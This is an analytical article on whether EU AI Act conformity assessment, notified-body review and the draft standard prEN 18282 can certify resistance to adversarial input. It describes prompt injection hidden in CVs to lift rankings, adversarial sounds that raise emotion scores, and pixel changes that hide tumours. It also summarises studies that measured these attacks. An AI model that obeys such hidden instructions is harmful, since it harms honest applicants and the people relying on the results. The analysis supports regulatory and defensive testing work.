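# Can conformity assessment under the EU AI Act certify that an AI system resists adversarial input?

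## What the AI Act asks of systems under attack

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a small number of practices and places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI inside products such as medical devices and AI in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Before selling such a system or putting it into use, a provider must show that the system meets a set of requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. Article 15 requires these systems to be resilient against people who try to change what they do, including those who use only a carefully built input. It is less clear how much a conformity assessment can establish about that resilience.

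Suppose an employer uses a large language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text, to rank a few hundred CVs against a job description. One applicant has added a sentence to their file that tells the model to rank them first. A person looking at the page wouldn't see the sentence, but the software that extracts the text picks it up. Some months earlier, the tool's provider completed its conformity assessment and declared that the tool complies with the Act. The employer would like to know whether the assessment covered a CV like this one, and how persistent an applicant it allowed for.

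Applicants do attempt this. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs held by the recruitment-software company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence the software in about 1% of them. More than nine in ten of these passages added material for the software to count in the applicant's favour, such as lists of skills or invented experience, rather than giving the model instructions. The 1% estimate depends on detectors that the team built and then checked by hand on a small sample, so it is better read as an order of magnitude.

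*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text works. Two models were each asked for a strict ranking of ten synthetic CVs for an IT support specialist vacancy, with one sentence added to one CV. When all ten candidates were equally experienced, a sentence instructing the model to prefer the candidate raised that CV by about 4.1 places on average in DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 2.4 in GPT-4o-mini. A sentence of simple praise raised it by 4.2 places in DeepSeek-V3.2 but by only 0.6 in GPT-4o-mini. When half the pool had ten years of experience and half had five, the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places in DeepSeek-V3.2. The advantage shrank as more CVs included the sentence, and in the equally experienced pool with DeepSeek-V3.2 it was close to zero once about 80% did.

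These small experiments used one vacancy, two short sentences and models that have since been surpassed, and the effect sizes will not transfer to a commercial product. They do suggest that the tool's weakness depends partly on how many other applicants are cheating, which a provider cannot fix in the product and an assessor cannot determine by examining it.

### Adversarial input and the threat model

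The hidden sentence is one form of adversarial input, which is any input that an attacker builds to make an AI system err or act against its intended use. An older form is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. The standard illustration is an image that a model classifies differently after small changes to its pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. In prompt injection, which is specific to language models, an attacker places instructions in the model's input, either directly or inside a document the model reads, to change its behaviour. This works because a language model receives its task and the material it works on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should treat as instructions.

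Definitions of prompt injection vary. Zhang and colleagues count hidden skill lists, even though these contain no instruction. A narrower definition that requires an instruction would cover fewer than a tenth of their cases, but the rest would still be adversarial input. An assessor who tests only for hidden commands would therefore miss most of what applicants in that sample did.

No system resists attack in general, and a claim of resistance has meaning only together with a threat model, which sets out four things about the attacker:

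- Knowledge is what the attacker knows of the system. With full access to the model (a "white-box" setting) an attacker can calculate which changes to the text push the output towards the desired answer. Other attackers know only that some automated screening takes place.
- Access is what the attacker can change and observe. An applicant controls the whole document but may never see a score.
- Budget is what the attacker can spend, in money, time or number of attempts.
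- The goal might be a better rank, a wrong diagnosis or a leaked file, perhaps with the added condition that no human notices.

In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the applicant has complete control of the PDF, common editing tools and a general awareness that employers use such software, but cannot query the system or learn how it works. A different applicant might obtain the same product, or a similar model, and try fifty versions of a CV before sending the best one. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one tuned to the particular defence in place. A tool that withstands the first applicant could still fail against the second, so an employer reading a test report that omits the threat model could not tell which kind of applicant the result covers.

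The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, so it also depends on what counts as a result. Baxi and colleagues counted any rise in rank, even from ninth to eighth place. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for the same setting, counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. For an employer who interviews the top three candidates, the second definition better reflects the harm, and it can give a much lower rate for the same system.

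### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full wording. The July 2026 amendments did not change it, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not quantify "appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the term using two other articles. Article 8(1) ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken its measures, as long as that risk is acceptable. The appropriate level is therefore a judgement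 about a particular system at a particular time, and it can rise as defences improve. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page likewise treats the thoroughness of robustness testing and the strength of cybersecurity protections as matters to assess in context, not as yes-or-no questions.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. It mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues treat the future benchmarks as covering cybersecurity too. The paragraph's wording allows this, but the Commission could comply with that wording without supporting any benchmark for attacks. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

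Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. It calls for technical and organisational measures and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later operations.

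Paragraph 5 covers attacks and has three parts. The first requires a high-risk system to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" exploit a weakness in it to change its use, outputs or performance. The second requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The third concerns weaknesses specific to AI, and requires solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. It lists manipulation of training data (data poisoning) and of pre-trained components (model poisoning), confidentiality attacks, "model flaws", and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", with adversarial examples as the named instance.

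The words "where appropriate" qualify the specific measures but not the general duty in the first sentence. The provider of a system that reads only its own sealed sensor might reasonably argue that defences against adversarial examples are unnecessary. The provider of a CV-screening tool would find that hard to argue, because every input comes from a stranger with an interest in the result. The Commission's short summary of the article, which has no legal force, lists adversarial examples among the attacks to prevent but omits the qualifier, so a provider who relied on it would think the duty stricter than it is.

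Prompt injection is not on the list, but it fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake, and Nolte and colleagues regard the list as open-ended. A lawyer might still ask whether a job applicant who injects a prompt through a CV is an "unauthorised third party", since the employer invited the CV. The more natural reading is that the employer invited the applicant to submit a document, not to alter the ranking, but no court has ruled on this.

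### Accident and attack

The Act treats what engineers call adversarial robustness mostly as a matter of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes of failure and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. On this reading, the Act's "robustness" corresponds to what machine-learning research calls non-adversarial robustness, meaning performance that holds up when, for example, a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the images look slightly different. They trace the split to the drafting history. The Commission's 2020 White Paper listed resilience to attacks under robustness and accuracy, its first draft of the Act moved attacks to cybersecurity, and Recital 27 of the final text partly reflects the older arrangement.

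The division is hard to apply. Hidden text in a CV may be a trick or may be left over from a template, and one of Zhang and colleagues' detectors needs a separate step to distinguish intentional manipulation from accidental artefacts. The model may respond to both in the same way, but on this reading paragraph 4 covers the leftover text and paragraph 5 covers the trick. Several things change for an assessor depending on which paragraph applies.

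The AI Act may require different levels of resilience to faults and to attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults and "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer from this difference that the Act requires slightly less of providers where attacks are concerned, since a provider controls its own faults better than it controls outsiders. The inference is plausible but rests on a small difference in wording. "As possible" also allows for what cannot be done, while the first sentence of paragraph 5, on attacks, contains no such allowance. They argue more convincingly that the Act cannot require complete resistance, because nobody can anticipate every type of attack and attackers adapt to each defence.

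Testing for attacks also differs from testing for accidents. For accidents, an assessor can sample the variation that the system will meet in ordinary use and estimate how often it fails. But if a tool handles 99 of 100 ordinary variations correctly, an attacker will search for the hundredth, and the 99% success rate is a poor guide to how long that search will take.

Paragraph 4 expressly requires organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The CV provider's main defence might be a rule that a recruiter must open the original file of every shortlisted candidate. It is uncertain how far such a rule would count towards resistance to attack, although the deployer (the Act's word for the organisation using the system) has separate duties to use the system as instructed.

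Certificates from other regimes can also replace part of the assessment. Article 42(2) presumes that a system certified under a recognised scheme of the EU Cybersecurity Act meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The Cybersecurity Act's concept of cybersecurity includes accidental as well as deliberate causes, which Nolte and colleagues see as a conflict with the AI Act's narrower use of the term. A new Article 42(3), as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, makes a similar link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. An assessor who receives such a document has to find out whether it is based on any testing with adversarial input.

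Another mismatch is that the Act regulates systems, while most research on adversarial robustness tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the assessor should examine each component and then combine the results. The CV tool supports their conclusion. Its weakness begins in the software that extracts text from the PDF, and one of Zhang and colleagues' detectors compares the extracted text with an image of the page, without involving the ranking model. A test of the model alone would miss both the entry point and the easiest repair.

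Nolte and colleagues also propose testing whether a weakness is specific to AI by replacing the AI model with a rule-based program and seeing whether the weakness goes away. In hiring, a hidden instruction to the model would have no effect on a program that only counts keywords, but a hidden list of skills would still fool it. Oddly, then, hidden skill lists, the most common trick in the hireEZ data, are not an AI-specific vulnerability by this test, and only the general duty at the start of paragraph 5 covers them.

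### The assessment and its dates

Article 3 defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Under internal control, the provider carries out this process without a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess other companies' systems. CV screening falls under internal control, so the employer has no certificate from an outside body, only the provider's signed declaration of conformity.

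A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets one has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it satisfies the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. The standards for Article 15 are still in draft.

An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the standards and the national assessment frameworks were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have until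 2 August 2030 to comply. A CV-screening tool that a private employer buys in 2026 could therefore run for years without any assessment under Article 15.

For the systems that do undergo an assessment, there are two views of what it can certify. On the first, it can certify resistance, so a favourable result would mean that the system withstands a stated class of attackers, to a stated degree, for as long as the result is valid. The first sentence of Article 15(5) supports this view because it describes how the system must behave. On the second, assessment can certify only that the provider identified likely attacks, chose defences it could justify, tested them and kept records. The repeated use of "appropriate" and the acceptance of residual risk support this view. Since the text allows either reading, the choice depends on whether a test carried out before release can predict what an attacker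 manages afterwards.

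## When an outside assessor is involved and what it may test

Finding out what an attacker could do to an AI system requires trying attacks on it, and before release few people other than the provider can do that. Article 43 of the AI Act determines whether an outside assessor, called a notified body, can too. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. Where a notified body is involved, it can see the documents, the data and sometimes the model, but the Act largely leaves it to decide whether anyone tests the system with attacks.

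### Who assesses which system

Article 43 provides two procedures, internal control under Annex VI and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. AI inside a regulated product instead follows the procedure in the law for that product.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), standards fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only under Annex VII |
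| Biometric systems, standards missing or applied in part | Annex VII | Notified body |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8), such as education, employment and credit | Annex VI | None |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The product's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Sectoral law | Depends on the sector; Article 43 does not apply |

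Biometric systems are the only listed use for which Article 43 provides an outside assessment. They include remote identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and emotion recognition, which infers feelings from a face or a voice. The provider may assess its own system, known as internal control, only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards or common specifications, technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part. The Commission could therefore restrict just a weak clause on adversarial input, and the notified body would assess that part alone.

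Suppose a company sells an insurer software that infers from callers' voices how distressed they are and moves the most distressed up the complaints queue. The Act bans emotion recognition of employees and pupils, except for medical and safety uses, but not of customers. A caller could jump the queue by playing a background sound computed to raise their distress score. If the high-risk duties applied today, the company would need a notified body, because there would be no harmonised standard to apply. If the standards are ready before December 2027 and the company follows all of them, it can declare conformity itself. Outside assessment of biometric systems is therefore partly a temporary measure that will shrink as standards become available.

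When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale, acts as the notified body. For police use this will often be a data protection authority, which would need the same access and testing skills as a commercial assessor.

The July 2026 amendments add another special case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, inserts a new Article 75(1e) that makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party assessment of two groups of systems. The first group is systems whose provider, or its corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second is systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. In practice this mainly concerns biometric systems, because most listed uses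 never need a third party and the rule for the first group excludes Annex I products.

If the company behind the distress score had also trained the speech model, it would apply to the Commission. The Commission must then entrust the tests to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf but is paid directly by the provider. The Commission can withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly. This arrangement doesn't change the content of the tests, but it appears to take the choice of assessor away from the provider. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) recounts that scholars have complained for years that the assessor is a private company under contract to the company it assesses. Taking the choice away from the provider answers part of that complaint.

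The CV-screening tool has a simpler route, in which the provider does the assessment itself. Employment is point 4 of Annex III, so the provider follows Annex VI whether or not standards exist. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 and that its technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, including Article 15. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. A provider that never considered hidden text in CVs will not notice that its documentation omits this attack.

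Annex VI also has no equivalent of the post-approval surveillance that Annex VII requires, as Jacobs and colleagues note. A market surveillance authority can demand the file later, but it will normally need a reason to look, such as a complaint. A rejected applicant is unlikely to know that a rival's CV contained invisible text. Article 43(6) does allow the Commission to extend all or part of Annex VII to the other listed uses, taking into account the notified bodies' capacity.

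### What a notified body may examine

Annex VII combines an audit of the company with a review of the system. The provider of the distress-scoring software, for example, needs a notified body as long as the standards are missing.

The audit under point 3 concerns the quality management system, meaning the company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems. The notified body determines whether these meet Article 17, which requires, among other things, risk management, monitoring of systems in use, and test procedures before, during and after development. An auditor can learn whether the company looks for attacks, who does so and how it handles what they find. The test plan might cover background noise and regional accents but not callers who try to raise their own scores. The audit cannot show how the software responds to such callers, and a company with excellent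 procedures can still sell a model that is easy to fool.

Smaller companies may give the assessor less information. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized enterprises meet certain elements of quality management in a simplified manner. They and somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, may also use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept. These companies must still meet the degree of rigour that compliance requires. If the form has no room for the details of attack tests, the assessor has to know that they are missing and request them.

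The review under point 4 starts with the technical documentation. Annex IV requires it to include the test procedures, robustness metrics, signed and dated test reports, and cybersecurity measures. An assessor can see from these which attacks the provider tried. If the report gives a success rate for 500 manipulated recordings but does not explain how the testers made them, the assessor should treat the figure as incomplete because part of the threat model is missing.

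Point 4.3 gives the notified body full access to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and as far as its task requires, including by remote connection. This access helps the body detect tampering with the training recordings. It also helps the body check whether the provider tested its defence on the same manipulated recordings it used to train it, which inflates the result, but it cannot reveal attacks that nobody has yet recorded.

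The most relevant provision is point 4.4, which lets the notified body require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must itself carry out adequate tests, "as appropriate". It could hire a specialist to spend two weeks trying to raise the distress score, adjusting each attempt based on the last. It could also rerun the provider's own recordings and confirm the figures. Both count as tests under the Annex, which sets no minimum effort, number of attempts or threat model. Because the duty to test begins only when the assessor is dissatisfied, an assessor who does not know what a good attack test looks like may accept inadequate tests and never run its own.

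The strongest tests are white-box tests, which use the model's internal parameters. Point 4.5 gives the notified body access to the model only if it needs that access to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and makes a reasoned request. Access remains subject to trade secrets law. An assessor could argue that testing without the parameters can never rule out a better attack. The provider could reply that no caller will ever have the parameters. That reply is weaker if the software uses a publicly available speech model, since a caller could then develop the adversarial sound on their own copy.

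A provider that rents its model from another company may not hold the parameters either. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement that gives the provider the technical access it needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaches punishable by a fine. The paragraph does not mention the notified body, so an assessor's access to a rented model depends on what the two companies agreed.

After the review, the notified body either issues a certificate stating its conclusions and any conditions for validity, or refuses and gives detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate's conditions could help address adversarial input. For example, an assessor might make the certificate valid only where a member of staff can overrule the queue.

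Under point 5 of Annex VII, the notified body carries out periodic audits after approval. It may also visit the premises where the company designs and tests its systems, and run additional tests on systems it has certified. Annex VII sets no interval for the audits, while Article 44 allows a certificate for a listed use to run for up to four years. During an audit, an assessor could learn of an attack that appeared after release and check what the company did about it. The assessor would depend heavily on the company's own monitoring, however, and a company that cannot recognise manipulated calls will not be able to report them.

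### AI inside regulated products

The third example is software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans. Someone with access to the hospital's files might change a few pixels so that the software misses a tumour. AI in a product counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices meet this condition. The provider follows the Medical Devices Regulation, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, so there is no separate AI procedure. A system that is both a medical device and a biometric system also follows the medical route. This would apply to software that infers depression from a patient's voice if its maker sold it as a medical device.

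Jacobs and colleagues worked out what this borrowing means for each product category. All four work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, and they state that their views are not necessarily its own. From the laws in Annex I, Section A, they built a table showing which assessment procedures, alone or in combination, a manufacturer may choose for each category. Because they studied legal texts and did not observe assessors at work, the table shows what the law permits but not how often manufacturers take the lighter options.

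Most of the procedures are standard modules, lettered A to H, from a 2008 EU decision on product rules, and each module is available for some product. Annex VII closely resembles module H1, in which a notified body audits the whole quality system and also examines the design. Few of the product laws allow H1. Many allow module B, in which the notified body examines the design and a specimen, followed by module C, in which the manufacturer itself checks that later units match. Others allow module F, verification of finished products, or module G, verification of a single unit. None of these four modules requires an audit of the quality management system.

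The original Article 43(3) did little to fill this gap, because it carried over the parts of Annex VII on data, tests and model access but not the audit or the surveillance. A manufacturer that chose modules B and C could therefore have an AI component certified without any outsider examining how the company would respond to a new attack. Jacobs and colleagues consider a single inspection inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque. Their argument concerns unpredictable behaviour in general, but it applies at least as strongly to attacks, because an attacker can start work as soon as the inspection ends.

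The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have reversed the problem by adding the audit of the quality management system but deleting the sentence that carried over points 4.3 to 4.5 and the fifth paragraph of point 4.6. Under module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, the assessor would then not have had to test or inspect the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could pass because their maker is well organised. BSI (2026), a British certification company that sells such assessments, asked lawmakers to restore the deleted references so that notified bodies could examine the datasets.

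The adopted text restores them. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, and applies points 3, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, the fifth paragraph of point 4.6 and point 5 of Annex VII. The warning therefore no longer holds for Section A products that go to a notified body, whichever module their maker chooses. The journal accepted the article in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, after the regulation was dated but before it appeared in the Official Journal, so a reader who relies on the article alone will mistake a dropped proposal for the law.

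Some products can still pass with little or no outside examination of the AI. Certain product laws, including those on toys and some boats, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer keeps this option if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Under the same provision, a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose a third-party procedure. In such a case, protection against adversarial input depends entirely on what the standards prescribe and what the manufacturer actually does.

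Machinery no longer follows this route. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect include Article 15 and the duties on quality management, but not Article 43 or Annex VII. Jacobs and colleagues list module H as an option for makers of machines whose self-learning components perform safety functions, so the gap they warned about could reopen for a factory robot, depending on how the Commission drafts the new rules. The other machinery entries in their table describe the rules before the move.

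Most custom-made medical devices are excluded as well. The Medical Devices Regulation requires a notified body only for the riskiest custom-made implants, so AI in the other custom-made devices never counts as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues regard this as a legislative error that needs urgent correction, but the Omnibus leaves it in place.

A new Article 2(13) could narrow the requirements themselves. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection. The matching AI Act requirements, possibly including those in Article 15, may then apply only in part. Recital 37 of the Omnibus lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the AI-specific risks on which the AI Act complements product law, so limiting the rules on attacks would be hard to justify, though the text permits it.

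The hospital will see an ordinary medical-device certificate for the scan software, with no separate finding on Article 15, because Article 43(3) does not carry over the paragraphs that create a separate AI certificate. Medical-device law also lets notified bodies review the technical documentation of many medium-risk devices by sample, and Article 43(3) does not settle whether they may sample the AI documentation in the same way. If they may, an assessor could approve the manufacturer's procedures without opening the file on this product.

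### Which bodies may carry out assessments

A conformity assessment body can act under the AI Act only after a national notifying authority has checked and designated it. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* page gives 2 August 2025 as the date these rules began to apply. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, designates bodies for radio equipment. It expects the authorities that already oversee other product sectors to take on the same role under the AI Act, unless the government or legislature decides otherwise. Across the EU, delays in setting up such authorities were among the reasons for the postponement.

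Article 35 requires the Commission to publish a list of designated bodies and keep it up to date, and that list is the authoritative source for their number. The Bundesnetzagentur's page gives no number for Germany. DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*, a copy of the article on a German consultancy's site, shows that the list must also state the activities each body is designated for. These matter more to a provider than the total, since a body designated for lifts cannot certify the scan software.

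Article 43(3) lets bodies already designated under a Section A product law assess high-risk AI in their own sector if the authority that designated them has checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act. Those paragraphs require a body to be independent of providers, to take no part in designing the systems it assesses, to be professionally competent, and to have enough expert staff. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. The duties for AI in products start on 2 August 2028, so a body that applies on the last day leaves its authority about six months to decide.

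Recital 18, however, describes the interim power as lasting 18 months after the Omnibus enters into force. That would end it in January 2028, before the first product needs an assessment under the new duties. The article sets a deadline for applying but does not state that the power lapses. A recital cannot override an article, so the reading under which the power continues should prevail. Even so, a manufacturer planning a launch in August 2028 would be wise to ask its notified body for proof that it has applied.

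Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, has complained about the timing for some time. It told the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would jeopardise enforcement and delay new products, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. After lawmakers agreed on the Omnibus, Team-NB added that its members might need an entirely new designation under the AI Act, and objected that the extension for medical devices was only one year.

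Team-NB's members have a direct interest because they earn their income from these assessments and would save money if designation were easier. In its submission on the Omnibus, Team-NB (2025) described their work as vital to the protection the Act aims for. Instituto Pedro Nunes's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*, a summary by a Portuguese innovation institute, reports that the submission also raised possible reimbursement for extra work caused by incomplete files.

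The interest does not make the complaint wrong, and a commentator interviewed by Medical Device Network partly supports it. He attributes the delay to the designation process rather than to the bodies being unready. If he is right, the authorities can solve the problem by processing applications faster. If there are too few qualified people, faster processing will not help, and attack testing is likely to suffer before paperwork does. An assessor with a queue of clients can review a provider's test report in days, while a serious attempt to break the system takes longer and requires skills that fewer people have.

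### Whether anyone checks that assessors can attack

Accreditation is the usual way for a notified body to prove its competence. A national accreditation body, such as DAkkS, confirms that the assessor meets an international standard for the kind of work it does. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends one standard for each procedure, and Jacobs and colleagues compiled these recommendations:

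- EN ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products and services, is the recommended standard for Annex VII and for most of the product procedures. The association's reason is that Annex VII covers technical documentation as well as an audit of the company.
- EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, for bodies that audit management systems, applies in several cases to module H. Because it covers only organisations, the association adds a requirement that auditors know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it.
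- EN ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies, is the recommended standard in three cases. According to Jacobs and colleagues, none of the three prevents a full examination of a high-risk system.

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these requirements generally suit the AI Act. Their conclusion covers whether an assessor can examine both a company and a technical system, but not whether the assessor is skilled at finding new attacks. They work for an accreditation body, so they have some stake in the view that accreditation works.

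None of these standards requires assessors to show that they can attack an AI system. Neither does EN ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It is not the recommended standard for any of these procedures, but it would matter if a laboratory ran attack tests for a notified body. It may even discourage adaptive attacks, because it expects laboratories to use validated methods and produce results that others can repeat. A fixed attack suite, which is a set of attacks chosen in advance and run unchanged against every system, fits that expectation more easily than the work of a specialist who invents a new approach after each failure, much as an attacker would.

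Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added, lists the codes that define what each body may assess, and none covers robustness or security testing. A provider therefore cannot tell from the Commission's list which bodies have ever tested a model with adversarial input. The codes cover the product laws, biometric systems (including a separate code for emotion recognition), and technologies such as text, images, audio, generative AI and agentic AI. The assessor of the distress score would need the codes for emotion recognition and audio, and the assessor of the scan software would need those for medical devices and images.

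*Recital 126*, as reproduced by DATUREX, lists independence, competence, the absence of conflicts of interest and "suitable cybersecurity requirements" among the conditions for notified bodies. In Article 31 the cybersecurity condition concerns the body's own organisation, so meeting it is not evidence of testing skill. However, Article 31(11) requires permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI system and the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. A notifying authority could interpret this to mean that an applicant must show it can break a deliberately weakened model before designation. The Act does not require such a trial or rule it out.

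## What the draft European standards accept as proof

The AI Act does not specify how much resistance to attack is "appropriate" or how hard an assessor should test for it. Harmonised standards should make both more predictable. The relevant draft for attacks on AI is prEN 18282, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC released for public comment in May 2026. It appears to require a documented process that includes attack tests, and it probably lets the provider decide which test result counts as a pass. That last point is an inference, because most of the draft is not free to read.

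### The chain in prEN 18282

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC on AI, wrote the draft at the Commission's request to support Article 15(5), the paragraph on attacks. The free sample of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, and ends partway through clause 3. The requirements are in clauses 5 to 12, which are only in the paid version. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs at least €149.80. Readers who have not bought the draft can see only the headings and page numbers of these clauses, which show the topics and the length of each but not the requirements.

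The headings form a chain of seven steps. For the CV-screening tool, the chain might run as follows:

1. Circumstances (clause 6): the provider describes how employers use the tool, and notes that strangers write every input.
2. Vulnerabilities (clause 7): the software that extracts text from a PDF passes on words that no human reader can see.
3. Threats (clause 8): an applicant hides an instruction or a list of skills in the file.
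4. Risks (clause 9): the provider decides which threats matter, which it will accept, and how they fit into the risk management that the Act requires anyway.
5. Measures (clause 10): the provider adds a filter for invisible text.
6. Tests (clause 11): the provider tries hidden text on the tool with the filter in place.
7. Documentation (clause 12): the provider records all of this, and tells employers what they need to know in the instructions for use.

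Clauses 7 and 8 each end with a part on links to the other steps, so an assessor should be able to trace a threat back to a weakness and forward to a measure. The assessor can easily see when the file lists hidden text as a threat but contains no measure against it. Tracing these links won't reveal a threat that the provider never thought of.

In a standard, normative text binds anyone who claims to comply, while informative text is advice. The draft's examples of threats, vulnerabilities and measures are in Annex A, which is informative, so they are not a list of attacks that every provider must try. The draft also has no normative references, so it does not require anyone to use a test method from another standard.

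### Which attacks the definitions cover

The draft distinguishes several kinds of attack involving adversarial input. An adversarial example differs from a normal input by "a small perturbation". Direct prompt injection puts instructions into the system's input, and indirect prompt injection puts them in data that the system processes later, such as a document. Model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs.

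A CV with a hidden instruction is a clear case of indirect prompt injection. Most of Zhang and colleagues' sample consisted of hidden lists of skills and experience. These contain no instruction and are hardly a small perturbation, so they fit only the definition of model evasion. A provider could leave them out of its tests by skipping that broad category. The title of clause 10.3, "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", would support an assessor who objected.

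The draft's definition of cybersecurity for AI systems could also weaken what an assessor can demand. It defines cybersecurity as the "activities necessary" to make a system resilient. This describes what the provider does, not how the system behaves, so it fits the view that an assessment certifies a process.

The draft defines cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption from an incident, and a note links it to harm to an organisation. When a cheating applicant reaches the shortlist, the honest applicant who drops off it is harmed, but the provider may lose nothing. The introduction also mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, and the draft's general definition of risk follows the Act. An assessor should insist on that wider meaning in clause 9, where the provider decides which risks are relevant and which to accept.

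The draft is more lenient towards providers than Article 15(5) on organisational measures, because its scope and its definition of a control both include them. The rule that recruiters must open the original file of every shortlisted candidate could therefore count as a measure under the standard.

### Measures and tests for adversarial input

Clause 10 applies the five verbs of Article 15(5) to each group of attacks. For adversarial attacks and model evasion, clause 10.3 has separate parts on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them, over two to three pages. Clause 10.6, on threats to generative AI including large language models, takes up about a page and has no such parts. The definitions connect prompt injection mainly with generative AI, so the measures against it are probably in 10.6. If so, the draft gives less space to prompt injection, the attack the CV tool most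 needs to withstand, than to the older adversarial and evasion attacks.

Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, has four parts:

- general requirements
- identification of relevant attacks
- design and execution of the tests
- assumptions about the attacker's knowledge

The last is useful to an assessor because it suggests that a test report must state what the attackers knew. A report on the distress-scoring software would then have to disclose whether the testers had the speech model's parameters or only heard its output. No heading mentions how many attempts an attacker gets. Test design may cover this, but if the draft leaves it out, a provider could report the success rate after one attempt per CV and omit the rate for an applicant who makes fifty.

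Clause 11.8 covers "composite and red-team testing". Red-team testers play the attacker and choose their own methods, so this clause is the most likely to cover adaptive attacks. The heading does not make clear whether every provider must use a red team, only some must, or the committee merely recommends it. The difference matters because a system can pass a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts, as later experiments have repeatedly found.

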